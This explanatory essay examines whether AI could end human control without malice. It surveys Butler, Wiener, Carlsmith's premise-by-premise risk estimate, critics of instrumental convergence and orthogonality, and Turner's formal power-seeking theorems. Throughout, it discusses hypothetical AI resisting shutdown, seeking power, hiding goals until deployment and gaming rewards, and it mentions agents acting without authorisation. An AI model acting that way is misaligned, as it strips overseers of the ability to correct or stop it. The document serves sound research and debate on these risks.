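# Could AI end human control without meaning harm? The arguments, the evidence and the critics

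## What it means to lose control to machines that intend no harm

Loss of control, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that matter to them. It is a possible future outcome, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Much of the concern among researchers is that a very capable system could take decisions away from people while pursuing an ordinary goal, with no wish to hurt anybody. This differs from the version familiar from films, in which machines turn on their makers and attack them.

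The physicist Stephen Hawking gave this worry its best-known form in October 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. A teacher of AI asked how to respond to students who thought Hawking believed in "evil AI". The teacher thought that software has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed that the media had misrepresented the matter and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent system (one that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of cognitive work) would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who bears ants no ill will but still floods an anthill in the valley.

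Hawking's comparison assumes that AI would be as far above humans in power as an engineer is above an ant, and that its plans would take no account of human interests. He did not argue for either assumption in that answer. When asked whether he meant current systems or early preparation for a distant future, he chose the distant future and added that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive.

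Newcomers to the subject may confuse malevolence, indifference, harmful service and misuse. Malevolence is wanting others to be harmed for its own sake. The engineer who floods an anthill shows indifference, since the flooding is a side effect that nobody weighed. In harmful service, a system considers people's interests, or some version of them, and overrides their decisions for their own good. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is the classic case. Its robots must serve people and guard them from harm, so they stop people from doing almost anything, because almost anything carries some risk. In misuse, a person has the bad intention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that misuse can occur while the system does exactly what its user asks. These problems need different remedies, since a perfectly obedient machine would never override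 people for their own good but would also help a criminal.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by whether anyone intended the harm and, separately, by whether the system succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did. Hawking's engineer is a case of unintended harm caused by success. The usual way to fix bad technology is to make it work better, but more of what Hawking calls "competence" makes a system that reaches the wrong end more damaging.

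### From Butler's letter to Wiener's bottle factory

Samuel Butler, later the author of *Erewhon*, described this idea long before the computer, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that people were building the creatures that would succeed them as rulers of the earth. Each year they gave machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for the human race. He wrote that the machines would have "no evil passions" and expected them to rule kindly. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off.

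Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. He allowed that machines might eventually reproduce by themselves, which would undermine this reassurance. The letter is partly a joke, with speculation about courtship between steam engines, but it ends with a serious test. Butler called for the destruction of every machine and said that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

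*The Machine Stops* (1909), a story by E. M. Forster, describes servitude of that kind. People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. One character complains that people built the Machine to do their will and that "we cannot make it do our will now". Few others notice. When odd sighs begin to spoil the music, a lecturer named Vashti protests to the repair committee and asks to complain to a higher body. The committee tells her that such complaints must go through the committee itself. After a while she comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. Although people know their own duties, nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Then it breaks down, and the people who depend on it die in the dark. In both Forster's story, where the machine fails, and Hawking's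 scenario, where it succeeds, people lose the power to intervene well before the catastrophe.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for a BBC radio discussion programme in 1951. He said people should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler's *Erewhon* describes.

Norbert Wiener explained how this could happen, which the earlier versions had not done. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by disputing an assumption he thought was common, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so its operators can always step in and change course. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted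 their play using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

Wiener also warned that a machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, which makes later criticism useless. He argued that people need both the power to stop a machine and the knowledge, in time, that they should. He compared the situation to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because the brain gets no signals about the body's position. The instructions therefore have to be right at the outset. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt an owner who learns six months too late that nobody is buying them. A machine trained on war games may win on points in a way that destroys the nation. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, Wiener wrote, they had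 better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's conclusion holds only if people cannot interrupt the machine. A wrong purpose is a nuisance in a machine they can interrupt, but it may be a disaster in one that is too fast or too opaque for that. One can therefore accept everything he wrote about badly chosen purposes and still doubt that AI systems will become impossible to interrupt.

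None of these writers' arguments depends on a hostile machine, but machines in fiction are more often hostile. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the world the word "robot", artificial servants slaughter most of humanity in anger, and in the Terminator films a defence computer becomes murderous as soon as it becomes self-aware. But in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew because their readiness to shut it down seems to endanger the mission, and the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* seizes the world to carry out its instruction to prevent war. Both resemble the danger Wiener described. Hostile-robot plots add consciousness and hatred, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the mechanisms of harm require neither. A machine's lack of hatred therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous.

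### Control, agency and disempowerment

Human agency is people's ability to shape their own future through their own decisions, alone or together. People can delegate a great deal without losing it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights keeps its agency as long as it can reprogram or remove the software. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that agency requires a practical ability to set a system's objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangement, but does not require people to supervise the system's every action.

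Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions from the AI literature, defence, aviation and nuclear power, and found none that policymakers could readily apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it reserves the term for catastrophes, and notes that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since people might survive on the margins of a world they no longer run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much broader definition, based on people's ability to set and achieve goals. On that view, it has long been possible for people to lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

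The choice between these definitions affects what counts as evidence, so two writers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened. Suppose a program keeps running for an hour after being told to stop, until an engineer cuts it off. People lost control for that hour under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because they regained it easily.

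Disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over what happens to them. It overlaps with loss of control but differs from it. A runaway program that engineers stop the same day disempowers nobody for long. A population could lose its influence even if no machine ever refused an order, because people could no longer give orders that mattered. This could happen even while laws still named human officials as the people in charge.

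Disempowerment becomes permanent when people also lose any realistic way to regain their agency. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for the two losses. *H* describes how much agency people have at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). *Q* is the probability that people keep their agency or eventually recover it, given that some hazardous process has begun. A low *H* may be temporary, as it is for a country under occupation that later regains its independence. A low *Q* means that permanent loss is likely, but doesn't show that it has occurred. Even a long failure to recover doesn't prove permanence without an explanation of why every route back will stay closed. The numbers attached to *H* only indicate a direction, from less influence to more, and are not a calibrated scale. *H* also doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so a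 society in which a handful of owners command all the machines could score high or low depending on who does the measuring.

People could permanently lose power and still live comfortably. Butler's well-kept domestic animals might live longer and eat better than their ancestors, but whether they have been harmed is a question of value that measurement can't settle. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life.

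### The sense in which a machine has a goal

Most current debate concerns language models, which are programs that take in some text and calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. Their makers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program's predictions fit an enormous body of text, rather than writing its rules by hand. They then usually train the model further by reward. The model attempts a task, people or another program score the attempt, and an automatic procedure shifts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Wiener's checkers programs did something similar on a tiny scale, weighting features such as the value and mobility of the pieces and revising those weights to favour what had won past games.

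A model that only answers questions is limited in what it can do. An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code terminal. It chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next, often without anyone's approval in between. This autonomy comes from how people have set the system up. An autonomous system need not be conscious, or even reliable, since people can give wide permissions to a system that performs badly.

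Such a system has a goal in a minimal sense if naming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. If an agent keeps finding ways round obstacles to reach the same result, it is useful to describe it as aiming at that result. The checkers program aims to win in this sense. It selects the move with the highest score, and it doesn't need to feel anything to do so. A misaligned goal is one that shows in a system's behaviour and differs from what its makers or users wanted.

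A model's goal cannot simply be inferred from its training. The reward that shaped the model, the instruction that a user types and the objective that best describes what the model then does can all differ. Suppose that developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good code or to pass the tests by any available trick, and a perfect training score is consistent with both. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the training also does not establish that the model seeks reward itself once it is in use. The model may have no stable goal, in which case arguments about goal-directed systems do not apply to it and any harm it does needs another explanation.

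### Two routes to the same loss

People could lose control because an AI system evades or opposes their oversight, or because they hand over important decisions until they cannot take them back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls these active and passive loss of control, a division it takes from the International AI Safety Report. In the passive case, people delegate because of competitive pressure or because they trust the system's judgment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition, which applies only when no clear path to regaining control remains.

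Humans could lose control through what the system does (the active route) or through what people do (the passive route). The best-known argument for the active route is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as staying in operation or holding resources, help with most goals. A system might therefore resist shutdown for the sake of almost any task. The slow, cumulative form of the passive route is called gradual disempowerment. For example, a firm and its competitors may all be acting sensibly when they let software set their prices, even as fewer people know how to set prices themselves.

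A person who freely hands over a decision keeps control for as long as they can revoke the choice. Delegation alone is therefore not evidence of lost control. The passive argument holds only if revoking the choice becomes unrealistic, because people have lost the skills, because it would be ruinously expensive, or because the institutions that could have ordered it have become too weak. The two routes can also combine. A hospital that cannot function without a system will hesitate to switch it off, even when the system has begun to act against instructions.

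A complete case for either route has several links, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. Philosophical argument and mathematics can show what follows from assumptions about goals, but not that any existing system satisfies them. Measurements of capability show what a system can do, not what it will do or what others will let it do. Social theory can trace how institutions might come to depend on machines, but it relies on analogies with a past that had no such machines. In laboratory tests, models have overridden instructions in situations that the experimenters built. Incidents, including the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, happened outside experiments but are hard to interpret. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of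 them the surrounding environment had let the forbidden action take effect, so weak barriers were partly responsible. Bouke also examined 102 safety evaluations, none of which reported everything needed to estimate how such failures unfold. Studies of everyday use record which decisions people hand over today, but leave open whether they could take them back. Surveys measure belief, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

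## The philosophical argument that indifference is dangerous enough

Norbert Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes applied only to machines that people could not interrupt. Philosophers and computer scientists have since extended it by arguing that a capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent people from interrupting it. It is hard to give a machine exactly the goal people want, and making the machine more intelligent does not correct a bad goal. Whatever the goal, a machine is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and controls resources. A sufficiently capable machine may therefore override people because they could stop it, even if it bears them no ill will.

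### How a bad goal could lead to a struggle for control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the difficulty of choosing goals with an example in *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Suppose people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because running trials on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The system has followed its instruction without malice, but the people who wrote the instruction left out everything else they cared about.

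Developers now seldom write goals out this way and instead train systems by reward. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explains how this can go wrong in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The reward may follow a proxy, something that usually accompanies the result people want but can occur without it. In one case, researchers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

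A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward if another goal would have earned the same reward during training. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. Shields helped it against the monsters, but it kept wasting effort on shields in a world that had no monsters.

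Carlsmith grants that designers can usually fix such faults in weak systems. He expects fixing them to get harder as systems become more capable, because advanced AI is valuable partly for finding solutions that people would not think of. The side effects of such solutions are hard to check for in advance.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that we can't rely on a very intelligent system to notice that its goal is foolish. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other. By intelligence Bostrom meant, roughly, skill at working out how to reach a goal, and on that meaning the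 thesis is easy to believe. Carlsmith gives the example of suicide chess, in which players try to lose. A more intelligent program gets better at losing without ever concluding that it should try to win.

The thesis is only a claim about what is possible in principle, so intelligence and decent goals might still nearly always go together in practice. Carlsmith credits this point to the philosopher David Chalmers.

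The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. Steve Omohundro put it forward in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom later took it up. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to resist having its goal replaced, because the coffee would then be less likely to arrive. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help it too. Bales and colleagues apply this to a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Such a system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

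OpenAI saw a rudimentary form of this when it trained two teams of programs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, to keep the seekers from using them. Carlsmith cautions that the world was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the programs did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

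Power-seeking would make a faulty machine much harder to deal with. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. The fault may do serious harm, but engineers can correct it. If the system also resisted being removed from the grid, or broke into other computers to improve its calculations, the engineers would have an opponent. Contamination from a wrecked nuclear plant is also hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up.

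Bales and colleagues report that sceptics have questioned particular items on the list of useful means. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals. Dmitri Gallow concludes that only some of the proposed means plausibly help with most goals. Ben Goertzel argues more generally that human intentions and training will constrain the goals of future systems, which may be quite unlike a random sample of all possible goals. Several researchers have tried to prove theorems about which actions serve most goals. If Goertzel is right, those theorems would need a further premise about the goals that developers actually produce.

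### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. He has in mind AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

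| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
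| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He had some doubt about the second premise because collections of specialised tools might do most tasks without any system that plans. On the third, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. A system might behave well only until its developers released it, but he considered this fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about its own release and its deception would have to go unnoticed. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to give warning first, though he feared that less responsible developers would continue anyway and others would follow them. There is also a large gap between the fourth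 and fifth premises, because damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control.

Changing one or two estimates changes the result a lot. Someone who expects safe systems to be very hard to build might put 80% on the third premise, which doubles the result to 10.3%. Raising the fifth premise to 80% as well gives 20.6%. Someone more hopeful who puts the third premise at 10% and keeps the other original estimates gets 1.3%. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other original estimates gives 9.9%.

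When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, "depending on my mood" among other things. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can also mislead. People may hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so adding premises can make the product artificially low. They may also fail to imagine the world in which the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The check is weak because he already had the first answer in mind. He added that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, so on his own assumptions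 the product is a lower bound on the risk.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for catastrophe to occur. Eli suspects that people would give higher estimates of the risk if they asked instead what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. On the other side, Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discusses the subject with do so because they worry about it, and that very specific visions of the future tend to be wrong.

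### Whether the wish to dominate comes only from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think the argument wrongly treats the human desire to dominate as a feature of intelligence. Evolution often favoured ancestors who fought for status and resources, but a machine has no such ancestry, so they see no reason to expect it to want to dominate anyone. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Pinker denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors" and cites women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect.

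This reply does not answer the argument from useful means, which rests on the usefulness of power, not on the fact that people seek it. A coffee-fetching robot with no instinct for survival would still fail at its task if someone switched it off. Carlsmith adds that human modesty depends on circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is great and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. For a system with much greater abilities, many kinds of power might be as easy to get as the cheque.

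A stronger version of the objection is that AI developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to produce systems that leave power alone. They can penalise power-seeking whenever they see it, and the systems may continue to avoid it in new situations. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks it would be difficult, because a system would need an accurate picture of the world, including what it could gain from power, and yet reject every plan that used that knowledge. He calls this "a delicate dance". People do something similar with murder, which they rarely consider, but murder would seldom serve their aims anyway, so they give up little by ignoring it.

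Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered the evolutionary objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by arguing that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. They differ from one another, developers copy and build on the successful ones, and some spread more widely than others, which is all that natural selection requires. Competing companies and armies will keep whatever gives them an advantage. In his view, the systems that spread furthest will tend to be good at gaining influence and hard to replace, even if no designer wanted these traits.

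Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that blind selection produces selfish creatures, but that the selection of AI is not blind. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders chose dogs and cattle partly for docility. Developers and customers can likewise choose obedient, harmless AI systems. Even a fiercely competitive market would favour obedience if buyers wanted it.

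This reply is convincing for traits that buyers can see. A breeder can watch how a dog behaves with children, but a company that judges an AI system by quarterly results will select for whatever traits produce good results, including traits it cannot see. The domestication comparison also no longer applies if AI systems begin to copy and modify themselves without human direction. The pressure Hendrycks identifies could therefore act on AI, but its strength depends on who does the choosing and how much they can observe.

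### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI might escape human control and that a highly intelligent system might have a terrible goal. They deny that the two claims can be combined, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The claim about escaping control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The claim about terrible goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Humans use their general intelligence to ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them.

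Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The real program is harmless because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The imaginary one is supposed to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it is never supposed to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a system that can reason about the wider world well enough to plan a bank robbery could not also question the game. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

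In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He agrees that a superintelligent system could think about anything a human can, including its own final goal. But it could only judge whether another goal would be better by the standard of its present goal. In Bostrom's example, a system's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it already has.

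Häggström allows exceptions. The system would change its goal, for the sake of the paperclips, if a still more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the system complied, and offered a mountain of paperclips if it did. To the Go player, "better" means only "more games won". In that sense, the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false, and a more intelligent system would be less likely to believe it.

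In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reaches a similar conclusion by separating moral reasoning from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and have no motive to follow them. Some philosophers would object that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without feeling some motivation not to do it. Dung replies that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, these philosophers can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but their definition does not prevent the killing.

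A real guarantee would require objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and, having discovered them, would be compelled to act on. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but does not rule it out, and he concedes that his own defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable final goal. Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not save humanity. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, human bodies would be an inefficient use of matter.

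Müller and Cannon are right that the ability to reflect on goals is part of what makes humans intelligent, but they need the stronger claim that reflection would reliably lead to harmless goals. Bales and colleagues point out that many generally intelligent people in history threatened large parts of humanity without coming to adopt harmless goals. The argument that indifferent AI is dangerous may not require general intelligence, because a system could gain power by being very good at the particular tasks that bring it. Carlsmith's premises are about such systems. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that purely instrumental AI might do catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly.

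Their critics, however, reach much of their conclusion by assuming a machine with one fixed goal. Humans do not have one fixed goal, and language models may not either. Dung offers the best evidence that skill can be independent of goals in real systems. He notes that developers can train a program to excel at almost any reward, including a meaningless score in a video game. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

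### Wanting power and wanting it at any price

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the argument moves too quickly between three claims that sound alike. The first is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

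He gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid for their work, but few are willing to rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Many would not want to rule the world even if offered the chance. So proving that power would be useful to an agent does not prove that the agent will seek it, because its other goals may count against doing so.

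Thorstad argues that to cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or care about something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss. A slightly wrong goal would not meet either condition. A system that valued people's drinking green tea a little too highly, for example, would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. He finds that no existing example of a goal going wrong in training comes close to meeting these conditions, and that many of the examples involve very simple programs.

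This is the most damaging of the objections, because it accepts the individual steps and shows that the conclusion does not follow from them. Still, the bank example works only because Thorstad has values that compete with his interest in money. The difficulty of specifying goals leaves open whether AI systems will have such values and hold them firmly enough. Thorstad also asks whether a wide range of intelligent agents would go to catastrophic lengths, but Carlsmith's fourth premise is about only some of the systems that people deploy. A few people do rob banks, and society copes with them because they are no more capable than everybody else, which might not be true of a few badly misaligned AI systems.

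Carlsmith had anticipated part of the problem. He called the link between bad goals and power-seeking an empirical claim that might have exceptions, and said it was one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

### Whether understanding a value means acting on it

Russell's cancer machine follows its instruction without understanding what the people who gave it would want. Language models do not behave like that in conversation. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued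 in 2023 that this kind of moral understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit badly worded goals.

Thorstad makes the same point about goals that go wrong in new surroundings. In one experiment, a simple program that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to treat collecting keys as the goal. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Any current language model can explain why that was a mistake.

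All this weakens the older illustrations, in which a machine takes its instructions too literally. It was natural to fear such a machine when programmers had to write every goal in code, but a model trained on an enormous body of human writing has learned a great deal about what people usually mean.

But the argument also applies to machines that understand people well. Carlsmith expected capable systems to understand human wishes, since that is part of being capable, and thought the hard part was getting systems to pursue those wishes. If developers trained agents to obtain bananas in a complex world where success required a good understanding of people, the agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well for as long as it brought them bananas. Understanding people would also help a system hide a goal they would object to.

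GPT-4o's answer is therefore good evidence that it understands the value of human life, but much weaker evidence about what would guide its actions. The training that taught it to give the right answer may also have inclined it to act accordingly. To find out, researchers need to test the system in situations where it can act, where acting well requires giving something up, and preferably where it has no sign that anyone is watching. Experimenters have tried to build such situations for current models.

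Developers may also not need a system that fully shares human values. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot does not need to know its owner's politics. A system with quite limited values could be safe if it shut down safely or asked for guidance whenever it met a situation its designers had not intended. A system that cared only about the near future would have less reason to gather power whose benefits come late, although a very capable one might still do a lot of harm in a short time.

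### Plausibility and probability

Bales and colleagues advise readers to take arguments of this kind as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". By that standard the argument does fairly well, because it describes how people could lose power to a machine that means them no harm, and none of its critics has shown that this could not happen.

The argument also affects who has to prove what. If it is sound even just as a claim about what is possible, nobody can call a powerful system safe merely because something so intelligent must be good. A developer who wants to give such a system wide autonomy needs other grounds, such as evidence about its goals or limits on what it can do. Thorstad is right that people who predict catastrophe also need a strong argument, because their claim is so strong. That argument would have to be about the goals that real training produces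 rather than possible goals in general.

The argument cannot establish how large the risk is. Häggström reasons that, since nobody can be certain of the Moral Realism Tall Order, the risk must be greater than zero. That is correct, but it would also be correct if the risk were one in a million. He says he does not mean a tiny risk, and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. That figure, like Carlsmith's 5%, depends on further judgments about how AI will develop. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities he assigns to six premises, but those probabilities come from his views about technology, developers and governments, and the low and high values he considered gave results anywhere from 1% to 40%.

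## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Carlsmith had to rely on his own judgment to estimate how likely AI systems are to seek power. Some researchers have tried to support part of that judgment by proving that power is useful for most goals. Such a proof would also answer the objection that the wish to dominate comes only from evolution. If staying in operation and keeping options open were best for most goals, an agent that chose well would tend to do both, even if it had not evolved.

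In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues offered what they called the first formal theory of the tendency to seek power, and most later theorems build on it. Thorstad accepts the proofs but doubts that they show much about whether machines would disempower people.

### How the theorem defines power

The theory uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of learning by reward. It has a finite set of states, the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions that move the agent between states, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is to be there. The reward function assigns these numbers to all the states and represents the agent's goal.

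Later rewards count for less. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ × γ, and so on. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to stand in for highly intelligent agents.

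They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and being tied to a chair takes it away. In symbols:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E( V(s, γ) − R(s) )

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from s onwards when R is its goal. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions, weighted by their probability. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step, because a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ / (1 − γ). Power is therefore the reward per step that an agent could expect, from the next step on, if it received a goal at random and pursued it perfectly.

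### Why having more options usually wins

Turner and colleagues prove one result about states and another about actions. Under most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, meaning the same pattern of futures with different states in it. The second result applies when an agent must choose between two actions that lead into separate regions of states. If one region contains a copy of the other, the action leading to it keeps more options open and tends to be optimal.

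"Most" has a special meaning here. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and shuffling it moves the same numbers to different states. Across all possible shuffles of any reward function, the action that leaves more options open is best at least as often as the action that leaves fewer.

These results require an exact symmetry between the regions, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to find. They prove a less demanding version for a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular resting state if it could reach others, whether that state is shutdown or, for a robot, standing idle in the middle of a room. The robot can still cross the room and carry on, but it can't come back from shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, an agent about to meet a ghost does better by turning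 away under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is a single end state, or stay on and choose among three other end states. The agent is patient, so only the reward in the final state matters to it. Each of the four end states gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for 1/4 of reward functions and staying on is best for 3/4.

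Swapping rewards shows why most goals cannot favour shutdown. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with that of one particular state behind "stay on" produces a goal that favours staying on. These pairs alone mean that at least as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown, and goals that give the highest reward to one of the other two end states supply the rest of the majority. Staying on also gives the agent more power, because it can take the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, while after shutdown it gets a single reward, which averages 0.5.

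None of the goals in this example is about survival. But the example assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, knows every state in advance and has a goal picked at random, without favouring any state.

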